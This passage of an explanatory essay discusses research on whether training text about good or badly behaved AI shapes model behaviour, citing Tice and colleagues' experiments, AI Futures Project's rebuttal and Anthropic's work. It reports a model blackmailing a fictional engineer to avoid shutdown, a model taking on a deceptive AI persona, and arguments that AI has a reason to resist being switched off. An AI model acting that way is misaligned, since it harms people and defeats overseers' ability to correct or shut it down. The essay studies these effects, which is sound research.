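Ordinary discussion of AI made the models choose worse, but adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones. A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so the 51 percent rate is hardly evidence that the model preferred bad choices. The bad examples also had no effect on the held-back questions.

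Post-training weakened these differences without removing them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra examples of badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to recognise. Good examples also improved behaviour when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of training. The models given good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

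Choosing an answer is much easier than carrying out a deception, and these models were too weak for long tasks with tools. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers could not repeat them to measure how much the results varied by chance. Their post-training also left out several methods that leading companies use. In a separate test, good examples did not prevent the kind of hostility that Betley and colleagues produced by training a model on insecure code.

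Before this experiment, AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", had responded to the criticism that its scenario might teach models to misbehave. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining, that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies can filter their data. It adds that if bad stories can make an AI bad, a million stories about good AI should make it good. Tice and colleagues used about seven and a half million documents about good behaviour. Their results support this last argument well but count against the first, because the effect of those documents survived post-training.

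Tice and colleagues thank a group that calls itself Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of the stories. The CCRU's word has therefore reached AI safety research, where people are deliberately writing fiction to help bring about what it describes.

Anthropic found signs of the same effect in a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4, which had blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in a task with tools it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Models also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers think the model's original expectations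 about how AI behaves most likely came from science fiction, but they did not trace them to particular texts.

The evidence is clearer for one specific source. Transformer quotes Anthropic's report that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because transcripts from that research had entered its training data. But those transcripts described an experiment and did not predict takeoff.

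A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article gave a different explanation for bad behaviour. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, so fictional and real machines might misbehave for the same reason. Tice's experiment cannot settle this, because the small models it used could hardly plan. If the writer is right, better stories will help less as models get better at working out for themselves what serves their goals.

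The drop-in-the-ocean argument is also weaker for superintelligence than for AI in general. Millions of texts describe ordinary computers and assistants, but far fewer describe minds far beyond human level, and most of those predict that such minds will be dangerous. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem may become far worse when models start to think of themselves as superhuman. AI Futures Project similarly concedes in a footnote that if its scenario turned out to be eerily accurate, an AI might recognise itself in the story.
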